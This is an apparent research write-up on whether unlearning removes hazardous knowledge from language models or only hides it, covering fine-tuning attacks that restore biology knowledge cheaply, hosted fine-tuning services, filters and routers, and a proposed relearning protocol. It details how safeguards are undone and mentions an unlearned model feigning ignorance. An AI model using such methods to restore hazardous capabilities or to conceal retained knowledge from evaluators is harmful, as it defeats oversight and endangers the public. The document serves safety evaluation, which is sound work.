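Outsiders will rarely have a baseline that matches a closed model. They can build a partial baseline from the model itself by inventing 500 clubs, training it on 400 and asking about the other 100. Any rise above 25% on those 100 comes from test-taking habits, because the model can't have seen the answers. Outsiders can also compare how many training steps the model takes to memorize the invented clubs and the supposedly forgotten ones. If it learns the real clubs much faster, its weights probably still held some trace of them, although real clubs may also be easier to learn because they fit with other things the model knows,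 such as the history of their cities.

### Training on text about something else

A tester can avoid teaching the answers by fine-tuning on unrelated text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts about hazardous biology. They applied circuit breaking to copies of the model trained on ordinary data. Like RMU, this unlearning method scrambles activations on unwanted text. One version also included adversarial training, in which developers disturb the activations to provoke the unwanted answers and train the model not to give them.

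Fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid circuit breaking, with or without the adversarial training, and the models' scores on biology questions rose. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles on other subjects, which can't teach specialist virology, so the weights must have kept the knowledge. The filtered models were never taught this knowledge, so they provided a baseline that most studies lack. Their scores on the same questions did not change, but should have risen too if WikiText had contained useful biology.

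Fine-tuning on harmless articles showed which of these models still had the knowledge. Prompting had not separated them nearly as well. O'Brien and colleagues had first tried placing sixteen answered questions before the real one, and had also tried prompts optimized by a program. Filtering and circuit breaking resisted these prompts about equally well overall, and circuit breaking did better against the answered questions. Someone who could only send prompts would have had little reason to prefer either kind of model, and might have concluded that the circuit-broken one knew less.

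Other researchers had already found that retraining undoes unlearning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and Che and colleagues as evidence that jailbreaks, or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, can restore a lost capability at negligible cost. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Che and colleagues for the finding that even fine-tuning without hostile intent can undo safeguards. A customer who fine-tunes a model on company documents could therefore restore hazardous knowledge by accident.

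### Fifty documents against eleven methods

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) took models that had gone through eleven different unlearning methods and fine-tuned each one briefly in the same way, with five passes over 50 documents from the WMDP forget set, or about sixty training steps. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The table shows the biology results for seven of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO is the preference-optimization method that NPO builds on. Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on biology and 66% on the MMLU subjects furthest from the forgotten material.

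| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining | Other subjects after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 27% | 69% | 61% |
| RMU | 33% | 69% | 65% |
| SimNPO | 50% | 70% | 61% |
| NPO | 53% | 69% | 63% |
| DPO | 64% | 70% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 24% |

Among the first five methods, those that had lowered the model's score most were followed by the largest recoveries after retraining. The model regained 42 points after Adaptive-RMU, which had brought its score close to chance, and six after DPO, which had barely changed it. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because all five models finished within about a point of the original 70%. Each regained nearly everything it had lost, so those that had lost the most regained the most. The result is therefore better evidence that none of the five methods removed the knowledge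 than that some hid it less well than others.

New learning from the fifty documents is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, though Ataee and Triantafillou couldn't test this because they had no model that had never been taught the material. The documents are papers from the forget set, and fifty of them can't hold the answers to more than 1,200 biology questions. Retraining also restored knowledge that nobody had meant to remove. After Adaptive-RMU, the model's score on a small set of ordinary computer-security questions had dropped from 75% to 30%, and retraining brought it back to exactly 75%. Scores also stopped rising at about the original model's level, which fits the idea that retraining restored access to old knowledge and taught the model little that was new.

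The models unlearned with gradient ascent and GradDiff could no longer answer questions on any subject, scoring about 25% on each, and retraining didn't raise their scores. A tester who looked only at the hazardous questions would have picked these two as the successes, because they seem to have resisted retraining completely. Testers can avoid this mistake by also asking about unrelated subjects, before and after retraining.

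Small gains from retraining can also mean that unlearning had no effect. Three other methods left Llama-3.1-8B's biology score at about 70%, and it stayed there after retraining. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, nearly all the methods left the score on hazardous questions unchanged or raised it slightly. So these experiments show how easily retraining reverses unlearning in small models, but little about large ones.

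### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much deliberate retraining their filtered models could withstand. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. To attack the models, they fine-tuned them on the WMDP forget set for biology for two passes, totaling roughly 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA.

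Throughout the test, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to training meant to restore the hazardous knowledge, and they withstood more than ten times as much of it as the models with circuit breaking. A tester should expect this resistance if the knowledge has been removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier studies used fewer training steps and fewer distinct examples.

The scores need careful reading, because some WMDP biology questions can be answered without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and built a second version that hides the options and compares the probability the model gives each answer separately, corrected for length. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing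 on this second version. An attack on their activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught them tricks for multiple-choice tests. Deeb and Roger's retraining used multiple-choice questions, so it could have taught similar tricks. They had removed overlapping questions from WMDP, but a model could still learn to use the length of the options. Giving a never-taught baseline the same retraining would reveal the problem, because the baseline would learn the tricks too.

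A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested filtered models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking was better at preventing this because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it, so the model may add little.

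### When teaching from scratch is cheap

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model protects people only if it is hard to teach the model the subject from scratch. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, found a case where it wasn't hard. They studied protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of proteins. Some models got the full database, while others got versions with different groups of viral proteins removed.

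As intended, filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins widened with model size. Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size.

That took very little. They measured computation in exaFLOPs, each a billion billion arithmetic operations, and checked the models only at intervals, so each cost is a range:

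| Model size (parameters) | Computation to match the unfiltered model | 
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

The last row is the most expensive case in the study, at 47 to 79 US dollars of rented processor time. The planned fine-tuning run was about 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the relevant data.

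Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. One attack on all the weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about ten hours on a single high-end processor and cost roughly 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues had used 10,000 training steps as a measure of how strongly their models resist, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that number as the most training anyone would need to recover the lost performance. That is far more than the few hundred steps that undo most unlearning, but it still costs less than 100 dollars. The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and Maiwald and colleagues grant that some attackers would have neither.

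Larger models needed more training to relearn the removed knowledge. Models with 3 billion parameters needed at least three times as much as those with 650 million, and for predicting sequences they also needed a larger fraction of their pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford had found that this fraction shrank as their language models grew. Nobody has measured how much training a model as large as those sold by leading companies would need, so any extrapolation from these results is a guess.

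A fast recovery does not by itself refute a claim of removal, as the protein models show. Their training data contained no viral proteins (the strictest filter also took out close relatives), but they had learned so much about proteins in general that they picked up viral ones quickly. If a closed model recovers a subject after 50 dollars' worth of fine-tuning, it may have retained the knowledge, or it may have learned it quickly from the fine-tuning. A test with held-out facts can distinguish these cases when the facts are arbitrary, such as the founding year of a chess club, because general ability doesn't help a model guess them. The test is much harder to apply to skills and patterns, where learning part of the subject does teach the rest. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP for this reason, so their method measures the loss of facts, although much of what makes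 a model dangerous may be skill.

### How much depends on the recipe

A relearning test can fail because the tester chose poor fine-tuning settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Training does not bring back hidden knowledge if the rate is too low, and it damages the model if the rate is too high. Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates and reported the one that gave the best score on the held-out facts. This is a sensible way to look for an attack that works, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result a little, so a baseline model that was never taught the facts should get the same search. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single setting at the cautious end of the usual range, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

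Claims that a model resists retraining have often depended on the attacker's choices. One defence, RepNoise, fails if the attacker picks a suitable learning rate. Another, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks but fails against LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it is expensive and delicate to train. They also cite studies by Che's group and by Qi and colleagues, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing much less fluent. When a developer reports that a model resisted retraining, the result covers only the methods and settings that were tried, and it is stronger evidence if independent attackers chose them.

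Repeated sampling puts an upper limit on how often a model gives the right answer, but ten failed training runs put no such limit on how often an attacker's training would succeed. The tester picks training recipes by judgment, and an attacker may well pick one the tester didn't think of.

A result from Ataee and Triantafillou shows that a failed relearning attempt can be weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Gradient ascent left both Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B scoring about 25% on the hazardous questions and on almost everything else. The same fifty-document retraining recovered nothing from the Llama model, but it raised the Zephyr model's accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than 16 points on average, so Zephyr's weights still held a good part of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The Llama model may have kept as much and needed a different retraining recipe to recover it.

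## Running relearning tests through a developer's fine-tuning service

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can only submit training examples, choose a few settings and question the resulting model, whereas researchers who have a model's weights can try many retraining methods. The developer controls the rest of the training process, and several things it does there can keep a relearning test from recovering knowledge the model still has.

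### One job from upload to answers

Suppose again that a developer says its model has lost the founding years of 500 chess clubs. The tester plans to retrain the model on 400 of them and ask about the other 100, so that the training data can't supply the answers.

The fine-tuning job starts with a text file in which each line holds one example conversation, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Here, each conversation would be a question about a club and a reply giving its year. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples and suggests starting with fifty, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends 100 to 500, so 400 is a normal size. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns that a model trained on a file full of "I cannot answer this" will decline too often. A tester who adds many "I don't know" examples to discourage guessing could therefore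 train the model to withhold the years it recovers.

Next, the service screens the file. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tells the customer the type, such as violence or self-harm. The screening can be hard to predict. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe although its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. Questions about chess clubs should get through, but questions close to a hazardous subject may not. If the tester deletes examples until the file passes, the remaining examples will tend to be those furthest from the lost knowledge, and retraining on them may recover nothing for that reason alone.

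The training itself is only partly visible. OpenAI lets the customer set the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each change to its weights) and a learning rate multiplier. The number of training steps is

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

so 400 clubs, three epochs and a batch size of four give 300 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 steps against their filtered models. Even with a batch size of one, that would take 25 epochs here, if the service allows so many. The multiplier scales a learning rate that the service chooses, so the tester knows that one job trained twice as fast as another but not how fast either was. If the customer leaves the settings blank, OpenAI picks them according to the size of the file. Two jobs of different sizes may then run under different settings, so a tester who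 wants to compare them should fix the values.

On Google's service, the customer sets the adapter size, which determines how many parameters the job can train. A larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. A small one might be unable to undo a developer's unlearning, and the years would then stay hidden however long the job ran.

The tester can also miss a recovery that happens early in a long job. OpenAI saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each epoch but keeps only the last three. If the hidden years came back in the second of ten epochs and later training on the same 400 clubs damaged them again, the tester would never see the recovery. A three-epoch job avoids this because all its checkpoints are kept. The tester can then continue from the result, since OpenAI accepts a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job.

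A customer can upload a test file alongside the training file, and OpenAI reports the loss on it at each checkpoint, which could partly make up for the missing log-probabilities. If this is the usual loss, it is the average negative log-probability per token of the answers in the file. A tester could list the 100 held-out clubs with their correct years in the test file, then run the same job again with wrong years in the test file. Learning the question format should lower both losses about equally, so a clearly larger fall for the correct years would suggest that the model is recovering them. Filters on the model's answers can't hide this, because the model doesn't write any answers. But the loss is averaged over the whole file, so the tester can't see which clubs produced the change.

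After training, OpenAI checks the new model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, the customer can't use the model. In a test involving a sensitive subject, the jobs that recovered the most knowledge would be the most likely to fail, so a tester who kept retrying until one passed would be questioning the model that had recovered the least. The outcome can also change from one week to the next. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset of data analysis requests, and the model failed even though the same dataset and settings had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had since made an update to stop this from happening again.

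Finally, the tester questions the model through the same filtered service as everyone else. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro to write passages from novels, and for some famous books it often returned an empty reply. Each empty reply came with the code RECITATION and the book's title. A tester who scored these replies as failures would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the books it was reciting. This filter reacts to a match between the model's output and a known text, so a block is evidence of recall, unlike a block from a filter that stops every message containing "Caro-Kann". The tester should record the reason for every missing answer.

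### Unlearning again after the customer's training

A co-author of the WMDP paper has explained that the paper was mostly concerned with attackers who use a service such as OpenAI's fine-tuning API. The developer of such a service keeps the weights, so it can apply unlearning again after the customer's training and before the customer can use the model.

Unlearning again after fine-tuning would protect users from a customer who retrains the model to bring hazardous knowledge back, but it would spoil a relearning test. Suppose retraining raises the model's score on the held-out chess clubs from 27% to 66%, and the developer's second round of unlearning then lowers it to 27% again. The tester sees 27% before and after, which is also what they would see if the weights had never held the years. The tester has measured how well the service resists retraining, which is useful, but not what the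 original weights contain.

A tester can check whether the service suppresses a subject after training by also asking about the 400 chess clubs in the training file. A working model should learn at least some of them. To rule out training that was too weak, the file can include invented facts about an unrelated subject, such as the opening years of imaginary cheese shops. If the final model answers correctly about the cheese shops but about none of the chess clubs in the file, something in the service is probably suppressing the subject. The score on the held-out clubs is then not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

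The second round of unlearning can harm honest customers because unlearning can damage related knowledge. A biology company, for example, might pay for training that the developer then partly undoes. The safety check that OpenAI describes instead blocks a failing model and leaves the customer to fix the training data.

### Books recalled by production models

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that this kind of test can work on commercial models. They tested whether the models retained copyrighted books that they don't normally recite. OpenAI had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", so the experiment also tested that claim.

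The researchers cut novels into passages of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and fine-tuned three models to turn a summary back into the original passage. They trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the developers' own services with default settings, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, on a separate platform. In the main experiment, the training passages all came from novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test used 51 books by 32 other authors. The models were given only summaries of these books and wrote 100 replies to each summary. This applies the held-out design to text, since Murakami's novels don't contain the text of the test books.

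The score was the share of a book's words that the replies reproduced in runs of at least five words, leaving out phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% over the study's 81 test books, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After training on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books.

That average overstates how much the models recited at length. More than three-quarters of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of fifty or more, or about 3% of an average book. With 100 attempts at a detailed summary, some short runs will match by chance. Liu and colleagues compared the replies with unrelated books and estimated that chance matches were well below their results. They chose test books published before the models' knowledge cutoff. Adding a few later novels would have shown more directly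 what a model scores on a book it can't have read.

Some of the copied passages exceeded 460 words, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of fifty words or more. Runs this long are very hard to explain by luck, so the closed model's weights evidently held much of the book. Outsiders extracted that text without access to the weights.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the training text and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories brought back almost no long runs of text. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels worked because the models had probably been trained on them before, so further training brought back text they had memorized. The machine-written stories may also have failed because they are simpler than literary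 fiction, and the comparison covers only one test book. Still, a tester who retrains a model on invented examples and recovers nothing may just have chosen the wrong training data.

The second experiment used Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model released in versions from before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version scored as high as 92%. Assistant training lowered the scores to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised them to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The knowledge was certainly in the original weights, but fine-tuning apparently didn't recover all of it, so a relearning score is better read as a minimum estimate of what a model still knows.

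When the fine-tuned GPT-4o copied more than twenty words in a row, the copied text came from a different passage of the book than the one requested about 40% of the time. Liu and colleagues caught these cases because they compared every reply with the whole book. Checking only the requested passage would have missed them.

According to Liu and colleagues, Nasr and others (2025) had already fine-tuned production models and extracted memorized snippets of at least 50 tokens. In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues ran unlearning on GPT-4o through OpenAI's preference-tuning service and found that hosted tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

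None of these experiments tested a developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge. Assistant training discourages a model from reciting books but isn't meant to delete them, so the books were probably easier to bring back than knowledge a developer had tried to remove.

### Which closed models customers can still train

Fine-tuning services are dropping the models used in these experiments. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* confirms the company's May announcement that no customer of its self-serve platform can start a training job after January 6, 2027. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists example-length limits only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, all from 2024 or 2025, and not for any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model.

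OpenAI also plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026. A tester who used GPT-4.1 nano because it is cheap would lose the retrained model on that date, and nobody could then question the model again to check the result.

Microsoft sells training on some of the same models through its Foundry platform. A Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that from April, Microsoft would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. New customers had until March 31 to start. Existing customers could keep training the models until at least the end of September, so that option may already have closed. The resulting models should run until the end of March 2027. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, Microsoft will accept training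 jobs until it retires the base models.

It is less clear which models Google lets customers fine-tune. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer wrote in April 2026 that no Gemini 3 model could be fine-tuned. In June, another customer wrote in *Allowlist request* that Google's tuning menu offered only the 2.5 models. That same month, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported that Google's documentation now listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. StreamingMeme is a news aggregator, and its list of supported models omits the Gemini 3.5 Pro named in its headline, so a tester should check Google's menu before planning to use these models. The 2.5 models may also become unavailable. A customer in *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints* cites October 17, 2026 as the shutdown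 date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks whether fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day.

For Anthropic's models, the evidence is still the Tessl blog post about Amazon Bedrock, which doesn't show that Amazon offers fine-tuning for any recent version of Claude.

Closing a fine-tuning service makes suppression a more effective safeguard, because customers can no longer use the service to recover hazardous knowledge. It also prevents outsiders from testing whether the developer has done more than suppress that knowledge. Results from GPT-4.1 don't show whether GPT-6 Astra has lost the knowledge, because the two models have different weights and the developer may have treated their training data differently. The developer can still retrain its newest model and could let a chosen auditor do so. Without such an arrangement, the public has to rely on the developer's claims. Someone who stole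 the weights could still run the relearning test.

### A proposed protocol with harmless facts

The protocol below is a proposal. It is meant for a tester with an ordinary customer account, and it adds checks for the ways in which a hosted job can fail. The tester prepares three sets of four-option questions about founding years, with 200 clubs in each:

- chess clubs that the developer says the tested model has forgotten and that an older version of the model knows;
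- football clubs whose years the tested model knows;
- invented clubs, whose years no model can know.

The football clubs are the positive control, because the model is known to have the knowledge and the test should find it. The tester first hides those years by fine-tuning the model on example replies that pick one of the four options at random. The training covers all 200 clubs and continues until the model scores about 25% on them. The tester also uses a separate set of general questions to check that the model still works. Preference tuning, where the service offers it, would be closer to what developers do when they make a model unlearn a subject.

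The model must have learned about the football clubs in pretraining. A control built on newly taught facts, like Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, could fail for reasons unrelated to the test.

The tester then splits each set in half and retrains on one half:

1. Retrain the model with the hidden football years on 100 football clubs, once at each of three learning rate multipliers, and ask about the other 100. Keep the multiplier that recovers the most.
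2. With that multiplier, retrain the tested model on 100 chess clubs and ask about the other 100.
3. Do the same with the invented clubs, again starting from the tested model.
4. Retrain the older version on the same 100 chess clubs and ask it about the other 100.

The tester runs seven jobs, including the one that hides the football years. The tester chooses the multiplier using the football clubs, to avoid trying several on the chess clubs and reporting the one that happened to work best. However, undoing the developer's method might require a different multiplier. The tester uses the same number of epochs and the same batch size in every job, records any file or model that is blocked, and asks about both the clubs in the training file and the held-out ones. The tester asks each model all the questions in new conversations with search switched off.

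With invented results, the scores on the held-out clubs might look like this:

| Held-out clubs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Football clubs, hidden by the tester | 26% | 79% |
| Chess clubs, tested model | 27% | 58% |
| Invented clubs, tested model | 25% | 28% |
| Chess clubs, older version | 88% | 90% |

The model recovered the football years, so the service can undo at least one kind of suppression. Its score on the invented clubs barely changed, so practice with the question format explains little. By the formula from the earlier tests, the tested model recovered (58 − 28) / (90 − 28), or about 48%, of the older version's knowledge. With 100 questions in each row, the 30-point gap between the chess clubs and the invented ones is more than four times its standard error. The developer's claim to have removed this knowledge would be wrong for many of the chess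 clubs.

If the football clubs had instead stayed near 30% at all three multipliers, the tester would have no working test, and a score of 27% on the chess clubs would not be evidence for or against the claim. The tester might try more epochs or a larger adapter, or find that the service applies its own unlearning after every job. If the model had recovered the football years but not the chess years, the result would be more informative, though it would still not prove the claim, for reasons the next section explains.

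The positive control is fairly easy to pass. A customer's short fine-tuning job probably hides knowledge less thoroughly than a developer's unlearning, and it works differently from a method such as RMU, so a test that undoes the customer's version might not undo the developer's. The tester can make the control harder by repeating the hiding job with more epochs and reporting how much suppression the relearning job could still reverse.

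The older version is another weak point, because it must also be open to fine-tuning and it differs from the tested model in more ways than the removal. If the newer model learned less about chess clubs in pretraining, its ceiling would be lower, and the formula would understate how much of its knowledge came back.

To test a claim about a hazardous subject, the tester would replace the chess clubs with harmless facts from the same field, such as the years its journals first appeared. This keeps dangerous material out of the training file and makes the service less likely to block the job. But the developer's unlearning may have spared such facts. If the model answers questions about them correctly before fine-tuning, there is nothing to relearn, and the tester learns only that the unlearning didn't remove them.

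## Why suppression and removal can look the same from outside

All the tests described so far compare a model's answers with those of a model that lacks the knowledge. If a developer hides the knowledge well enough, the answers match, and asking more questions helps the tester very little. A short argument from probability theory shows how much it can help.

### Two models and a limited number of questions

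Suppose two closed models differ only in their knowledge of chess openings. Model H has the openings in its weights but does not reveal them, and model L never learned them. A tester is talking to one of the models and has to work out which.

Total variation distance measures how much two models differ in their replies to the same query. It adds up the differences between the probabilities that the models give to each possible reply and halves the total:

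distance = ½ × sum over all replies of |P_H(reply) − P_L(reply)|

The distance is 0 if both models give every reply equally often and 1 if they have no reply in common. Suppose H names the Caro-Kann in three replies per million and L guesses it in two. If they differ in nothing else, the distance is 0.000001.

Now assume that the distance is at most *e* for every query the tester could send.

1. The tester sends a first query. Since the distance is at most *e*, a mathematician can pair up the two models' replies so that they match in all but a share *e* of cases.
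2. While the replies match, the tester has seen the same text from either model and so sends the same next query. Each new query adds at most *e* to the chance of a mismatch.
3. After *q* queries, the chance that any reply has differed is at most *q* × *e*. If none has, the tester reaches the same verdict about both models.

The tester's advantage is the probability of saying "hidden" when talking to H, minus the probability of saying it when talking to L. From the three steps,

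advantage ≤ q × e

With *e* at 0.000001 and 100,000 queries, the advantage is at most 0.1. If H and L were equally likely to start with, the tester would be right at most 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Being right 90% of the time requires an advantage of 0.8, which means at least 800,000 queries. The bound holds even for a tester who knows exactly how both models would answer, so a real outsider, who has access to only one of them, would do worse.

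The assumption about *e* is demanding, and some published unlearning methods fall far short of it. In the experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues on invented authors, the NPO model leaked the answer in 20.6% of single replies and the never-taught model in 16.9%. At that distance of 0.037, the bound reaches 1 after 27 queries and no longer limits the tester. Ren and colleagues describe another way to tell the two kinds of model apart. When researchers put a question about forgotten material next to an ordinary one, the unlearned model failed the ordinary question too. A never-taught model would not be expected to do that unless its developer had also trained it to refuse the subject. Ren and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model still recognizes the forgotten material and responds by acting ignorant.

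The distance between the two output distributions can also be exactly zero. A GRAM model gives every reply the same probability whether a module has been deleted or only switched off, so no number of queries could distinguish the two cases.

### When a fine-tuning job separates them

A fine-tuning job is also a query, and it returns a new model. The tester can examine that model only by asking it questions, so the job and those questions together count as one long query. The bound still holds if *e* also covers these longer queries, but training can make *e* much larger.

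Suppression and removal can look the same from outside because models with different weights can produce the same output. Training can still affect those models differently, since the change it makes to the weights depends on their current values. For example, a tiny model might give each chess club's founding year as a number of years before or after the average. For club *i* it outputs m × kᵢ, where *m* is shared by all clubs and kᵢ is specific to that club. Two versions of this model, H and L, both have *m* = 0, so both output zero for every club. But in H each kᵢ is the true answer yᵢ, while in L it is a random number.

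The tester trains the model on the true answers for 400 clubs. If training reduces the squared error, each club initially adds to *m* an amount proportional to kᵢ × yᵢ. In H that product is yᵢ², which is never negative, so the amounts from the 400 clubs build up. Once *m* reaches 1, H also gives the right years for the 100 clubs that the tester held out. In L the products are negative about as often as positive, so they largely cancel. L can still learn the 400 clubs one by one, but this doesn't help it with the other 100.

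Real suppression is messier, but the hypothetical results at the end of the previous section follow the same pattern. In them, retraining brings back many held-out chess clubs but almost no invented ones.

The job can't separate the two models if the service fixes the switch *m* at zero and lets customers train only the other weights, because H and L then stay alike after any amount of training. They also stay alike if the developer repeats the unlearning after each job. The job also fails if L learns the subject as fast as H recovers it, which can happen when the subject takes as little training to teach as viral proteins did for the filtered protein models.

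### Near-chance scores from an unchanged model

A company can get near-chance scores on hazardous questions without changing its model's weights. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method for people who can only query a model through an API. The method puts a router in front of the model, which runs each question through two copies of a small language model, TinyLlama. One copy stays frozen. The researchers train the other on the forget set, the material to be unlearned, while keeping it close to the frozen copy on everything else, so their outputs differ most on questions about that material. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the frozen copy answers the question instead of the main model.

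With Zephyr-7B as the main model, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 51.0% to 25.7%, close to chance. Accuracy on the broad MMLU exam fell from 59.0% to 52.7% because the router also diverted some harmless questions. Xie and colleagues state that the main model "remains unchanged" and that their method reduces what the service exposes without erasing any knowledge.

They also used the invented authors in TOFU to compare the routed system with a model trained without the forgotten material. After a correction for length, the original model gave the reference answers an average probability of 78.4%, compared with 32.8% for the comparison model and 28.7% for the routed system. By this measure, the routed system appeared to know slightly less than a model that had never been taught the material.

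A persistent tester could probably still get past the router. On the largest set of invented authors, it caught 93% of the questions about forgotten material, and the other 7% reached a model that knew the answers. Xie and colleagues used the benchmarks' own questions, and rewording might get more of them through. So the distance between this system and a never-taught model is far above one in a million. But outsiders would most likely see a near-chance WMDP score, which shows nothing about the weights behind such a router.

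In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) try to remove the traces that unlearning leaves in a model's replies. The provider keeps the original model and an unlearned copy. The original drafts each reply, and the software compares how probable the draft is under the two models. If it is much more probable under the original, the software discards it and has the original write another without the rejected words. The original model therefore writes every answer that users see, and the unlearned copy is used only to detect which drafts to reject.

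Tiwary and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell replies about forgotten material from other replies, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 0.5 (always right). Across the unlearning methods they tested, the attacker scored between 0.10 and 0.37 without the extra step and between 0.11 and 0.15 with it. The step helped most for the methods that left the strongest traces and not at all for those whose traces were already best hidden. Tiwary and colleagues present the gap between the two models as evidence of deletion that a provider could show to users. But that evidence is about the unlearned copy, and users get their answers from the original. The paper's ethics statement says the approach relies on keeping the weights confidential and would carry severe privacy risks for open-weight models.

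### Filters and substitute models

Ordinary safety filters also shrink the distance between H and L, and the distance is zero on any question that a filter always blocks. A filter that scans the model's answers can leave a trace, as Google's recitation filter did in the experiments with copyrighted novels.

A service may also hand a flagged request to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, six Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, have classifiers that can decline a request before the model writes anything or partway through its answer. The response then carries a refusal label and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". API customers can choose to have declined requests retried on another model, and the response names the model that answered.

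After a conversation has switched models, the service may send later messages straight to the substitute for about an hour. These replies lack the usual marker of a handover, so a careless tester could mistake them for the original model's. Only the model name and the usage record show the switch. A tester can avoid the problem by leaving the retry option off, opening a new conversation for each question and saving the model name with every answer. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the evaluation software Inspect saves the model name automatically.

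Anthropic's apps have model switching on by default and notify the user when it happens. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the tester never typed can trigger a switch. Harmless questions can trigger one too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the journalist asked it "What is protein?" and was downgraded to another model. The same question worked normally a few days later. Anyone scoring Fable 5 on basic biology through the app that week could have been scoring a weaker model.

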